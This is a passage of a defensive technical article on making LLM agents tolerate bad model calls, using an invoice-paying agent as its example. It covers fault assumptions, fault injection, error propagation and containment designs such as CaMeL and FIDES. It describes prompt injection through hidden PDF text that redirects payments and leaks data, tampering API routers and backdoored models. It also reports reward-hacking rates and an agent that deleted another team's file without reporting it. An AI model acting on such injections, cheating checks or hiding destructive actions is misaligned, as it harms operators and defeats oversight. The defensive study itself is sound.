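# Designing AI agents that tolerate a compromised or misbehaving model call

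## What it means for one model call to go bad

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then carries out that step, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. One task usually takes many separate requests to a model, and any of the answers may be wrong. Fault-tolerant agent design means building the rest of the program so that one wrong answer does limited damage. Most of its ideas are older than language models, since engineers have spent more than half a century building computers that keep running when some of their parts fail. But a language model is an unusual part because it receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel, so a stranger who can get text in front of it may be able to steer it.

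### The agent loop

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a system prompt (the standing instructions that set the agent's role), a set of tools, and ordinary program code that passes material between the model and the tools. This code is the *orchestrator*. It sends the model a request containing the system prompt, the task so far and a description of each tool. The model returns text that includes an *action field*, which names a tool and its arguments. The orchestrator runs the tool, adds the result to the next request and repeats the process until the model returns a final answer. A *model call* is one request and the model's output.

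Some tools only fetch information, and others change something outside the agent. Sequeira and Iqbal divide the fetching tools into those that read data the operator controls, such as a contact list, and those that read what outsiders have written, such as incoming mail. The model doesn't run these tools itself. It produces text, which causes harm only if a person reads and believes it or the orchestrator acts on an action field.

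The running example is an agent that pays a company's invoices, which arrive by email. It makes four model calls per invoice. A planner sets the steps. A reader extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number. A matcher compares these with the purchase order, the company's own record of what it agreed to buy. A drafter writes the payment instruction, and code executes it. Only the drafter's output triggers a payment, but that output is based on the results of the earlier calls.

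Suppose the invoice is for €14,800 and the reader returns €41,800. That is a *bad call*, meaning a model call whose output is wrong or harmful, whatever the cause. Dependability engineers use more specific terms, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. Here the failure would be a payment of €41,800, the error is the wrong figure in the orchestrator's memory, and the fault is whatever led the reader to produce that figure.

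The distinction matters because many errors never reach the outside world. If the matcher compares €41,800 with a purchase order for €14,800 and the orchestrator stops, there was a fault and an error but no wrong payment. Avižienis and colleagues define fault tolerance as avoiding failures in the presence of faults, as distinct from fault prevention, which aims to have fewer faults. Buying a better model is a form of prevention, while the designs that follow deal with the bad calls that even a better model makes.

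### Four causes, and how many calls each one strikes

A wrong account number looks the same in the orchestrator's memory whether the model misread a digit or a criminal supplied it. The two causes differ in how many other calls go wrong at the same time. A popular remedy is to run *replicas*, several calls with the same job, and compare their outputs. Replicas are useful only to the extent that they do not all go bad together.

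Honest errors can be random or systematic. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can produce a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A random error affects a single call, and a second try will often expose it. A systematic error comes from the model itself. If an unusual layout leads the model to mistake an invoice's delivery-note number for the amount, every call to that model with that invoice is likely to repeat the mistake, and a different model may well make it too.

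*Prompt injection* is manipulation through hostile input. For example, someone sends an invoice whose PDF contains, in white letters on a white page, a notice that the supplier's bank details have changed and an instruction to use the new ones. Chu, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), attributes the problem to an inverted order of authority. Instructions from the developer should carry the most weight, followed by those from the operator, the user and finally the environment, yet most agents feed text from the environment back to the model as though it were authoritative. The injection threatens every call that reads the hostile text. Three replicas of the reader are all exposed because they open the same PDF, and if the reader copies the hidden notice into its output, the matcher and the drafter are exposed too. An agent with long-term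 memory may also store the text and act on it weeks later, in a session where nothing looks amiss.

In an *altered call*, the model's output was fine when it left the model, but something changed it on the way back. Companies often reach models through API routers, intermediary services that forward requests to several providers, and researchers have measured tampering by such routers. Whoever controls the router decides how many calls to alter. They can rewrite every output, or change only the account number in one call out of a thousand. Switching to another model doesn't prevent this if its outputs come back through the same router.

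Lastly, a model may misbehave by itself, with no attacker present when the agent runs. The cause is in the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so it is present in every call to that model even if few calls show it. Chu describes an especially awkward form, in which someone plants a hidden behaviour during training that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Testing may never trigger it, and standard safety training does not remove it. If the planner, reader, matcher and drafter all run on the same faulty model, one fault can corrupt all four calls.

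A *common-mode failure* occurs when several replicas fail on the same input for a shared reason. All four causes can produce one. Only chance slips can be relied on to occur independently in each call.

### Models that cheat without being attacked

Misbehaviour by the model itself, one of the four causes, is easy to observe, mostly as *reward hacking*, in which the model finds a shortcut that satisfies the check on its work without doing the work. NIST, the US standards institute, attributes this to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success on set tasks. If a task has an unintended solution that also earns a high reward, training can converge on that solution.

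The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and reports the highest cheating rate.

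| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% | Faisal |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

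In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. Although no one had tricked it, the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

These rates do not carry over to invoices, because a scenario must leave a shortcut open to measure cheating, and one run may contain many model calls. The margins of error are also large. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little. But such margins are far too small to explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, and even the lowest rate is one run in 125. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

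Rarely cheating and resisting attacks are also separate properties, so choosing a model for one doesn't ensure the other. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's separate test of prompt injection.

Misbehaviour can also spread from call to call. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and still 34% among those that saw one an AI reviewer had rejected. An orchestrator routinely places one call's output in the next call's input, so a bad output can do harm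 as an example even after a check has caught it.

### What a small error rate comes to

Suppose each call in the invoice agent has a 0.1% chance of being bad. Nobody has measured the actual rate for such an agent. If the calls go bad independently, the chance that all four are good is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, so about 0.4% of invoices, or 40 in a batch of 10,000, involve at least one bad call. In general, the chance of at least one bad call among *n* calls that are each bad with probability *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the same 0.1%, that chance is 3.9% for a task that needs 40 calls and 33% for one that needs 400.

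This result depends on calls going bad independently. If the rate stays at 0.1% but the four calls on an invoice always go bad together, the batch still contains 40 bad calls, but they fall on only 10 invoices. Fewer invoices are affected, but each of them has no good call left to catch a mistake. If only the reader's call were bad, the matcher would have some chance of catching the error.

Shared causes of failure have a larger effect on replicas. If a single reader call is bad on one invoice in a thousand, two calls that fail independently are both bad on one invoice in a million. If the two calls share every cause of failure, both are bad on one invoice in a thousand, so running the reader twice doubles the price and fails as often as running it once.

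An attacker can keep trying, so a fixed probability is the wrong way to model one. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 231 of them for an even chance against the first model and six against the second. Gray Swan's contests include several kinds of attack, so these numbers are only a rough guide to hostile invoices. But sending 231 invoices is easy, and a real attacker learns from the ones that fail.

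### Writing down a fault assumption

A claim that an agent "tolerates a bad call" is meaningless until the agent's builder has written down which bad calls it tolerates. This statement, called the *fault assumption*, covers which calls may be bad, how many may be bad at once, how badly they may behave, what the attacker can see and do, and which parts of the system the builder trusts.

The most cautious assumption about how badly a call can fail is the *Byzantine fault*, in which a component may behave in any way at all, including giving different receivers different false information. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a battle plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. The assumption suits model calls because a successful injection can produce almost any output. However, some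 designs prevent a call from sending conflicting outputs. If the reader returns one output and an honest orchestrator passes it to both the matcher and the drafter, the reader cannot give them different amounts. How many copies a design needs depends heavily on whether conflicting outputs are possible.

The assumption should also separate two promises. *Safety* means that the agent takes no wrong action, and *liveness* means that it eventually acts. (Avižienis and colleagues instead use "safety" to mean the absence of catastrophic consequences.) An invoice agent that never pays anyone is safe but not live. Most real designs give up some liveness for safety. They put an *acceptance test*, a check that an output must pass before the orchestrator uses it, before the payment, and they *fail closed*, taking no action when the check fails or returns no result. An attacker who cannot steal money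 can use each such check to block payments, so a builder may be able to promise safety against a hostile sender but liveness only when nobody is attacking.

Sequeira and Iqbal set a good example by stating their assumptions. They trust the orchestrating code, the system prompt, the tool implementations, the user and the underlying model, though they allow that hostile content may compromise the model while it runs. They treat tools that connect to third parties as open to compromise, and they exclude tampering on the network. Their defence blocks 94.3% of successful injections on two public benchmarks, and their assumptions show that this result doesn't cover altered calls or a model that was bad from the start. The 1982 generals paper, as described in lecture notes from Imperial College London, also assumes that the network delivers every message correctly. Anyone who applies its results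 to an agent behind an API router has to count an altered call as a traitorous general, or else has assumed without noticing that the router leaves calls unchanged.

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, so a part is "trusted" if the design does not survive its failure, whether or not the part is reliable. Chu offers a checklist of parties to consider: developer, operator, user, other agents, suppliers of models and software, and the environment. A design that assumes all six are honest is unsound. A design with replicas also specifies *f*, the number of faulty replicas it must survive, and usually trusts a *trusted voter*, ordinary code that compares the replicas' outputs and picks one.

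A first attempt for the invoice agent might read:

> For any one invoice, at most one of the four calls is bad. It may be any of the four, and it may output anything. The attacker writes the email and its attachments, knows the prompts and the model, cannot see the outputs, and may send any number of invoices. The connection to the model provider may alter outputs. The orchestrator, the purchase-order records and the bank connection work correctly.

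The opening sentence allows for only one bad call, which is false for the agent as described. A hidden notice in the PDF can pass from the reader to the matcher and the drafter. A connection that can alter one output can alter four. If all the calls go to one model, a fault in its weights affects them all.

The builder can revise the written assumption to say that all four calls may be bad at once. Comparing one call with another then guarantees nothing, and ordinary code is the only safeguard left before a payment goes to the bank. Alternatively, the builder can change the agent to remove what the calls share. For example, the reader could pass only the supplier, amount and account number to the matcher, or the matcher could run on another company's model, reached by another route.

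## Finding where an altered output does the most damage

The calls in the invoice agent look much alike in the code, but a wrong output from one may stop at the next call while a wrong output from another goes straight to the bank. Testers can measure this difference with *fault injection*, which means deliberately putting a fault into a working system and recording what happens. Engineers have long tested processors and memory this way and later applied the method to large web services, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues recount in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). In an agent, the tester replaces a right output with a wrong one.

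### Replacing one output at a time

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the agent on a set of realistic tasks without any faults. Record every call's input and output, and the final action.
2. Choose one call and write a wrong output for it, in the format that the orchestrator expects.
3. Run the task again. When the chosen call returns, discard its real output and pass on the wrong one. Let every later call run as usual.
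4. Compare the final action with the one in the clean run. Repeat over many tasks, then move on to the next call.

The share of runs in which the final action goes wrong is the *reach* of that output.

Zhou and colleagues send their clean runs through the same replacement code, with the replacement switched off, so that the fault is the only difference. They also leave out the 318 of 16,200 planned runs in which the fault never arrived because the agents stopped before reaching the chosen message. Each task needs repeats because model outputs vary from run to run. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones per task. Even 100 runs give only a rough answer. If 6 of them end in a wrong payment, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%.

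The table gives illustrative results for the invoice agent, not measured ones. Half of the invoices are valid, and the agent should refuse the other half because they disagree with the purchase order.

| Replaced output | Wrong payments, 100 valid invoices | Wrong payments, 100 invoices to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Planner: plan omits the matching step | 0 | 96 |
| Reader: wrong amount | 6 | 5 |
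| Reader: wrong account number | 93 | 4 |
| Matcher: reports a match | 0 | 97 |
| Drafter: wrong account number | 100 | 4 |

A builder who tested only valid invoices would conclude that the planner and the matcher are harmless. Both are there to stop bad invoices, so their failures show only when an invoice is bad. The reader's two rows differ because the purchase order in this example lists the amount but not the supplier's bank account, so the matcher can catch a wrong amount but not a wrong account number. The drafter's last figure is low because the orchestrator usually refuses the invoice before the drafter runs.

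### Quiet errors do more harm than loud ones

The damage depends as much on how an output is altered as on which call is altered. AgentChaos (2026), a testing tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, alters the responses that agents receive from model providers. In tests of 65 kinds of fault on five agent systems and four models, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty responses did more damage than the faults that looked most severe, because they passed through later calls unnoticed.

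*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar pattern for faults in tool responses. Five agent configurations passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which the data was faulty.

Zhou and colleagues altered messages between agents, each of which is one role in a pipeline, such as the reader or the matcher. They used 100 tasks and three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two from the Qwen family. Of 15,882 runs in which a fault arrived, 80.2% ended in failure. That figure overstates the share of wrong answers, because on some tasks a right answer without the required evidence counted as a failure. Where the records were complete, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate sign of trouble. The rate was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, and zero when the message carrying the evidence never arrived. An orchestrator can detect that it is still waiting for a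 message, but an incomplete message that otherwise arrives normally doesn't cause it to stop.

Whether later calls can detect an error depends on what other information they receive. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though only one of them gave the agent information that contradicted the fault. A tester should therefore record what information the later calls received. The matcher receives the purchase order, while the drafter receives only what earlier calls wrote. Contradicting information helps only if the model uses it, and *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents often pass on altered information without recognising that it was altered. In its tests on two benchmarks, where the information was altered mattered more than the kind of alteration.

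### Why a check at the end may come too late

The matcher can catch a wrong amount because the amount is still a number and a record of the right number exists. Many pipelines lose that advantage as they process the data. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured this loss in a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

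Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong figures across 140 questions, directly after the researcher's call. Most were dollar amounts off by 15–40%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role and no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. Adding a check at the end, using ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values, only lowered this to 58.4%. Running the same check after each of the first three calls lowered it to 16.2%.

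In one of their examples, a planted figure becomes harder to check as each agent builds on it. A company's cost of goods was $63.1 billion, and the planted figure is $71.2 billion. Code can find that number in the researcher's output and compare it with the filing. The analyst then computes that costs rose by 8.3%. No filing contains this percentage, so a check would have to identify the figures behind it and redo the calculation. The writer adds that the company faced "significant cost headwinds", a phrase that contains no number to compare.

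In Singh and Pawar's model of this process, an error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then becomes part of a narrative, and is finally invisible. This is a *Markov model*, meaning the chance of the next step depends only on the current one of these four states. They estimate the chance that an error gets past the check at each handoff as one minus the share of errors the check caught there.

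| Handoff | State of the error | Chance of slipping past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived figure | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | Narrative | 89.3% |

The chance that an altered output slips past all three checks is 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. Singh and Pawar therefore put the first check right after the first call and the second after the analyst. They consider the third not worth running when resources are tight.

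The measured survival rate was higher than the model's 10.6%, and they attribute the gap to rounding and reformatted numbers. Their detection figures suggest another reason, which is that errors that got past the first check mostly got past the others too, a common-mode failure. The three checks together caught 76.9% of the errors, barely more than the 75.4% that the first check caught alone. If the product were right, the checks would have caught 89.4%. The results support checking early, but the formula is too optimistic about adding more checks of the same kind.

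The comparison with the end check also overstates the advantage of checking early. The early checks could pass a correction to the next call, whereas the end check could flag an error but had no later call to correct it. An end check that fails closed, so that flagged reports are withheld, would do better. In a version of the pipeline that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a similar number matcher still flagged 67.1% of the planted errors in the last call's output, and an orchestrator could have withheld those reports. An end check suits the invoice agent even better, because the drafter's action field contains the amount and the account number as plain values. A final check can compare these with company records as easily as an early one can. Singh and Pawar did not test pipelines that pass such fields along instead of prose.

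Early checks also lowered the reports' average score for internal consistency, from 4.44 out of 5 with the end check to 3.93. In about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the next call did not replace it with the right one.

### One error in several calls

A planted error usually enters through one model call, but a hostile PDF may enter through several. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using questions that require facts from several documents. They ran each question with and without false information on three Qwen models and six workflows. When the false information reached a single call, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points. When it reached every call that read the shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate without false information,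 but it still lost 21 to 33 points when all of those calls received it. For the invoice agent, this is a reason not to forward the original PDF to the matcher and the drafter.

Testing every call in every combination soon takes too many runs, so Yu and colleagues built REPA, which predicts the effect of an error from local measurements. A separate model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each call's input and output differ between the clean run and the altered one. REPA then fits two quantities for each call: how strongly differences in earlier outputs affect its input, and how strongly a difference in its input affects its output. To make a prediction, REPA multiplies these quantities along each path and adds the results where paths meet.

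As an invented example, suppose the matcher passes on 0.5 of any difference in the reader's output, and the drafter passes on 0.8 of what it receives from the matcher. The path through the matcher then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the drafter also reads the reader's output directly and that path contributes 0.3, the predicted difference in the payment instruction is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 times the original difference. The real method uses matrices because it tracks four kinds of error at once.

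REPA ranked conditions by their effect fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A method that ignored the intermediate steps averaged 0.47. But REPA predicts how much the final text changes, which may not reflect the damage, since a single changed digit can redirect the payment and a large change in wording may not affect it. A builder could use REPA to choose which faults to inject first, but would still need to inject them.

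*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of attack on a ten-agent pipeline: hostile text in retrieved documents, false results that other agents accept, false signals that the task is complete, and an impostor that answers in place of a legitimate agent. Across 1,080 runs with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5, every kind succeeded in more than 60% of runs, and the pipeline recovered from at most 22% of successful attacks. Success rates varied by 25 percentage points between kinds of attack but by at most 7 between models, so Bappy and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability lies in the architecture, not the model.

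That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The paper defines success differently for each kind of attack, so part of the 0.25 may come from the definitions. Its figures also conflict. It ranks hostile documents as the most effective attack but gives them the lowest success rates, 0.61 to 0.72, and that range alone implies a gap of 0.11 between models. In Gray Swan's public contest, attack success differed nearly fortyfold between the most and least resistant models, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

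Builders can learn the most from the false completion signals. These travelled fewer than two steps on average because the remaining calls, including the ones that might have caught the problem, never ran. The planner's row in the invoice table shows this case. Agents can also stop early without an attacker. Bappy and colleagues found that agents ended a task early and skipped planned steps in 56 of 147 recorded runs from ordinary benchmarks.

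### Chains, hierarchies and connected groups

The invoice agent is a chain, but its calls could instead report to a supervisor or talk to one another. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared these three structures by making one agent faulty in each of six systems, two per structure, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat groups whose members all talk to each other, and 23.7 in chains.

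Zhou and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. When the messages contained faults, their flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, while the chain completed 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%.

The two results conflict less than the labels suggest, because in both studies the design that did best gave the deciding agent a second source of information. In the 2024 hierarchies, the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job. In the 2026 hierarchy, the supervisor relied on a single worker, while the 2026 "flat" design was a chain with a second route that carried the worker's evidence directly to the final decision. That route raised success by about 66 points when the evidence went missing on the main route, but by less than one point when the fault came before the two routes split. When the fault hit every route, none of 18 runs succeeded.

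More connections can also expose more calls to the same bad input. When Yu and colleagues tested designs on a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a fully connected group whose members all received false information, but only from 34% to 28% in a design with a feedback loop.

A second route also improves liveness more than safety. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues could compare directly, it cut the failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%, but the share of all runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. A second route therefore does little to prevent wrong payments unless something compares what arrives by the two routes.

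In a system of any shape, the calls that give instructions deserve extra attention. Huang and colleagues made one agent at a time faulty in two coding systems. Accuracy was lower when the faulty agent assigned the work (25.3% and 22.0%) than when it wrote the code (29.3% and 26.8%).

### Tracing a failure back to one call

In fault injection, the builder makes a chosen call return a bad output and checks what fails. After a real wrong payment, the builder has to work backward from the failure to the call that caused it. The final output doesn't reliably show which call was at fault, since the drafter may have correctly copied an account number that the reader got wrong.

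Planted errors can be used to train a model to find the responsible agent, because the tester knows which agent that is. *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to insert errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 9,533 failures labelled with the responsible agent and the type of error. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on them raised its F1 score for naming the right agent from 35.8 to 76.5 on the paper's own test set. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. On Who&When, a separate set of failures labelled by people, the score rose only from 49.9 to 51.1, below the 55.6 that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored without special training. Most of the gain apparently came from recognising the style of the planted errors. Naming the type of error was much harder, with a score of 9.9 on Who&When.

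A faulty call is easier to find when there is a clean run of the same task to compare against. Yu and colleagues disabled one call and compared each call's output with its output in a clean run. Picking the call whose output had changed most identified the disabled call 43% of the time. REPA, which first subtracts the change that earlier calls explain, identified it 77% of the time. However, they always disabled the first call, so any method biased towards early calls would have done well.

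Quiet errors are hard to notice and to trace. In the AgentChaos tests, attempts to diagnose truncated responses succeeded 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing diagnosis methods, with 275 controlled runs and ten types of fault.

A builder who has kept every input and output can also run fault injection in reverse. They replace the suspect output with a correct one, rerun everything after it, and check whether the final action is now correct. If it is, the suspect output was necessary for the failure, though an earlier call may have caused it. The builder therefore tests the calls in order, starting with the first, and stops at the first replacement that fixes the outcome.

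### Ranking the calls

Reach alone would put the drafter at the top of the invoice agent's list. But a wrong output is less dangerous if the action can be undone, or if ordinary code can recognise the error before the orchestrator acts. These three considerations combine into a simple rule:

> Priority = reach × loss that cannot be undone × share of wrong outputs that a simple check would miss.

All the outputs below lead to the same bank transfer, so the loss is the same for each and doesn't affect the comparison. The reach column shows the worse of the two results in the invoice table, and the share missed is again illustrative.

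| Output | Reach | Missed by a simple check | Product | Check available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's account number | 93% | 100% | 0.93 | None, as no record lists the account |
| Matcher's verdict | 97% | 20% | 0.19 | Code compares amounts but not descriptions of goods |
| Drafter's account number | 100% | 1% | 0.01 | Code compares it with the reader's |
| Planner's plan | 96% | 1% | 0.01 | Code requires the matching step |
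| Reader's amount | 6% | 1% | <0.01 | Code compares it with the purchase order |

The reader's account number ranks first by a wide margin. If the company stores each supplier's bank details and code checks the account number against them, that product falls close to zero and the matcher's verdict becomes the top priority. In an agent with several kinds of action, the calls would also differ in loss, so one that drafts an email for a person to review would rank far below one that sends money.

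For accidental errors, the builder should also multiply each call's average reach by how often the call returns a wrong output. Both figures mean little against an attacker, so the builder should instead use the reach of the most damaging wrong output that the tests have found for each call.

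## Limiting what each call can cause

The reader's account number topped the ranking because the company had no record to check it against. Adding such a record is a small example of *containment*, which means assuming that a call will go bad and designing the rest of the program to limit what the bad output can do. Containment can work the same way whether the cause is a misread digit, a hostile PDF or a faulty model. Every such design still trusts some part of the system, and the designs differ mostly in which part they trust.

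### Powers, formats, limits and rules

*Least privilege*, the oldest form of containment, means giving each part only the authority its job requires. The invoice reader needs no tools, and the matcher needs to look up purchase orders but not change them. Only the orchestrator should hold the bank login, which should permit only payments from a single account. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter rule for agents: once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

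Permission for a whole tool is too coarse to limit what a call can cause. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an attacker using an agent's permission to send email to leak data in a plausible message. Similarly, an agent that may make payments can pay the wrong account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore recommends tracking where data came from, in addition to applying least privilege.

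Restricting the format of a call's output also limits what the call can cause. With *typed outputs*, the orchestrator accepts only values of a set kind, such as an amount or one supplier from a list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a list carries somewhat more, and free text can carry any quantity. A notice about new bank details fits into free text but not into an amount field, so typed fields keep the reader from passing the notice on to the matcher. A value of the right type can still be false. The check digits in an international account number catch most misread digits, but they don't catch the substitution of an attacker's own account number, which also has valid check digits.

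Spending limits and delays restrict the action itself. Code can refuse any payment above €20,000, or any that would take the day's total above €50,000. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so code can also hold each payment until the next day to let a person cancel it, though this helps only if somebody checks the held payments.

All of these rules belong in ordinary code that fails closed. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested both failing closed and failing open, using a defence that compares the destination in a tool call with the one the user asked for. Sometimes the defence cannot determine what the user meant. A version that blocked these unclear cases stopped all 30 attacks but completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. A version that failed open let 5 attacks through without completing any more legitimate requests. Sending the unclear cases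 to the user stopped every attack and allowed 28 legitimate requests to be completed, though this assumes the user always answers correctly.

### A planner that never reads the invoice

Least privilege is hard to apply to one model that both reads the mail and makes the payments. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting the job between two models. In this *dual-model pattern*, a privileged planner receives the user's request and chooses the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined reader processes the untrusted text and has no tools. The reader's result goes into a variable, which the planner refers to by name. The orchestrator inserts the value only when it runs the tool, so the planner can order a payment to "the account in variable 3" without seeing the variable's value.

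Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns of this kind. Each gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing by way of those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the arguments of planned calls |
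| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns a narrow result | Falsify the result for its own document |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted values only by name | Falsify the values that the reader extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program, which ordinary code runs | Falsify values inside the program's steps |
| Context minimisation | The orchestrator deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Shape the query made from that prompt |

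*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known code-then-execute design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how it works. The planner writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their records. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy receives the arguments with their records and returns "allow" or "deny".

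### A poisoned invoice inside CaMeL

For the invoice agent, the planner might write this:

```
invoice = read_latest_invoice()
fields  = ask_reader("supplier, amount, account", invoice)
order   = find_purchase_order(fields.supplier)
if fields.amount == order.amount:
    send_money(fields.account, fields.amount)
```

The design no longer has a drafter, because the interpreter fills in the payment. A line of code now compares the amounts, which the matcher used to do. Suppose an invoice for €14,800 arrives with hidden text that tells the model to pay a new account and email the supplier list to an outside address.

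1. The planner has already written the program, so the hidden text cannot change its steps.
2. The reader obeys the hidden text. But it has no email tool, and no line of the program sends the supplier list anywhere, so that instruction has no effect.
3. The reader also returns the attacker's account number. The interpreter stores it and records that it came from an outside email.
4. The amount is right, so the program reaches `send_money`. The policy finds the email among the account number's sources and returns "deny".

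The attack fails only at the last step, and only because someone wrote a policy for the recipient. Without that policy, the interpreter would have sent €14,800 to the attacker, even though every step in the program was legitimate. Separating the planner from the reader stops a corrupted reader from adding steps, but it doesn't stop the reader from putting a false account number into an existing step.

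The policy also blocks legitimate invoices, since they arrive by email too. A better program takes the account from the company's supplier register and the amount from the purchase order, and uses the invoice only to choose which order to pay. Strict tracking would still mark both values as untrusted, because the program looked them up using an untrusted name, so the builder has to write an exception for values from the register. If the model that reads the invoice is fooled, it could still cause the company to pay the real supplier early for a real order.

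Two gaps remain in the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes *branch steering*, in which hostile data selects one of the branches that the planner wrote. If the program skips the matching step for urgent invoices, an attacker can avoid that step by writing "urgent". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses a flaw in the interpreter's tracking. Suppose the program sets `approved` to true and changes it to false only if the reader reports a problem. If an attacker fools the reader into reporting none, the line that would have marked `approved` as untrusted never runs. The interpreter still treats `approved` as trusted, although its value depended on the reader.

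### FIDES lets the planner react

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system at Microsoft, labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planner can pass the variable on unread or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable, but then all its later decisions count as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, also permits an action only if the decision to take it depends entirely on trusted inputs.

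This rule covers the decision to act, but the arguments need a separate rule. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email can still make the reader return an empty summary, which a trusted planner then sends. *SPA* (2026) compares policies written separately for each tool with policies that simply compare labels. Per-tool rules can express more, but the protection depends on every rule being correct and complete.

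### Blocked attacks and unfinished tasks

Most published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. In the tests that Costa and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES without policy checks. With policy checks, no injections succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and the hidden variables are meant to recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

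| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
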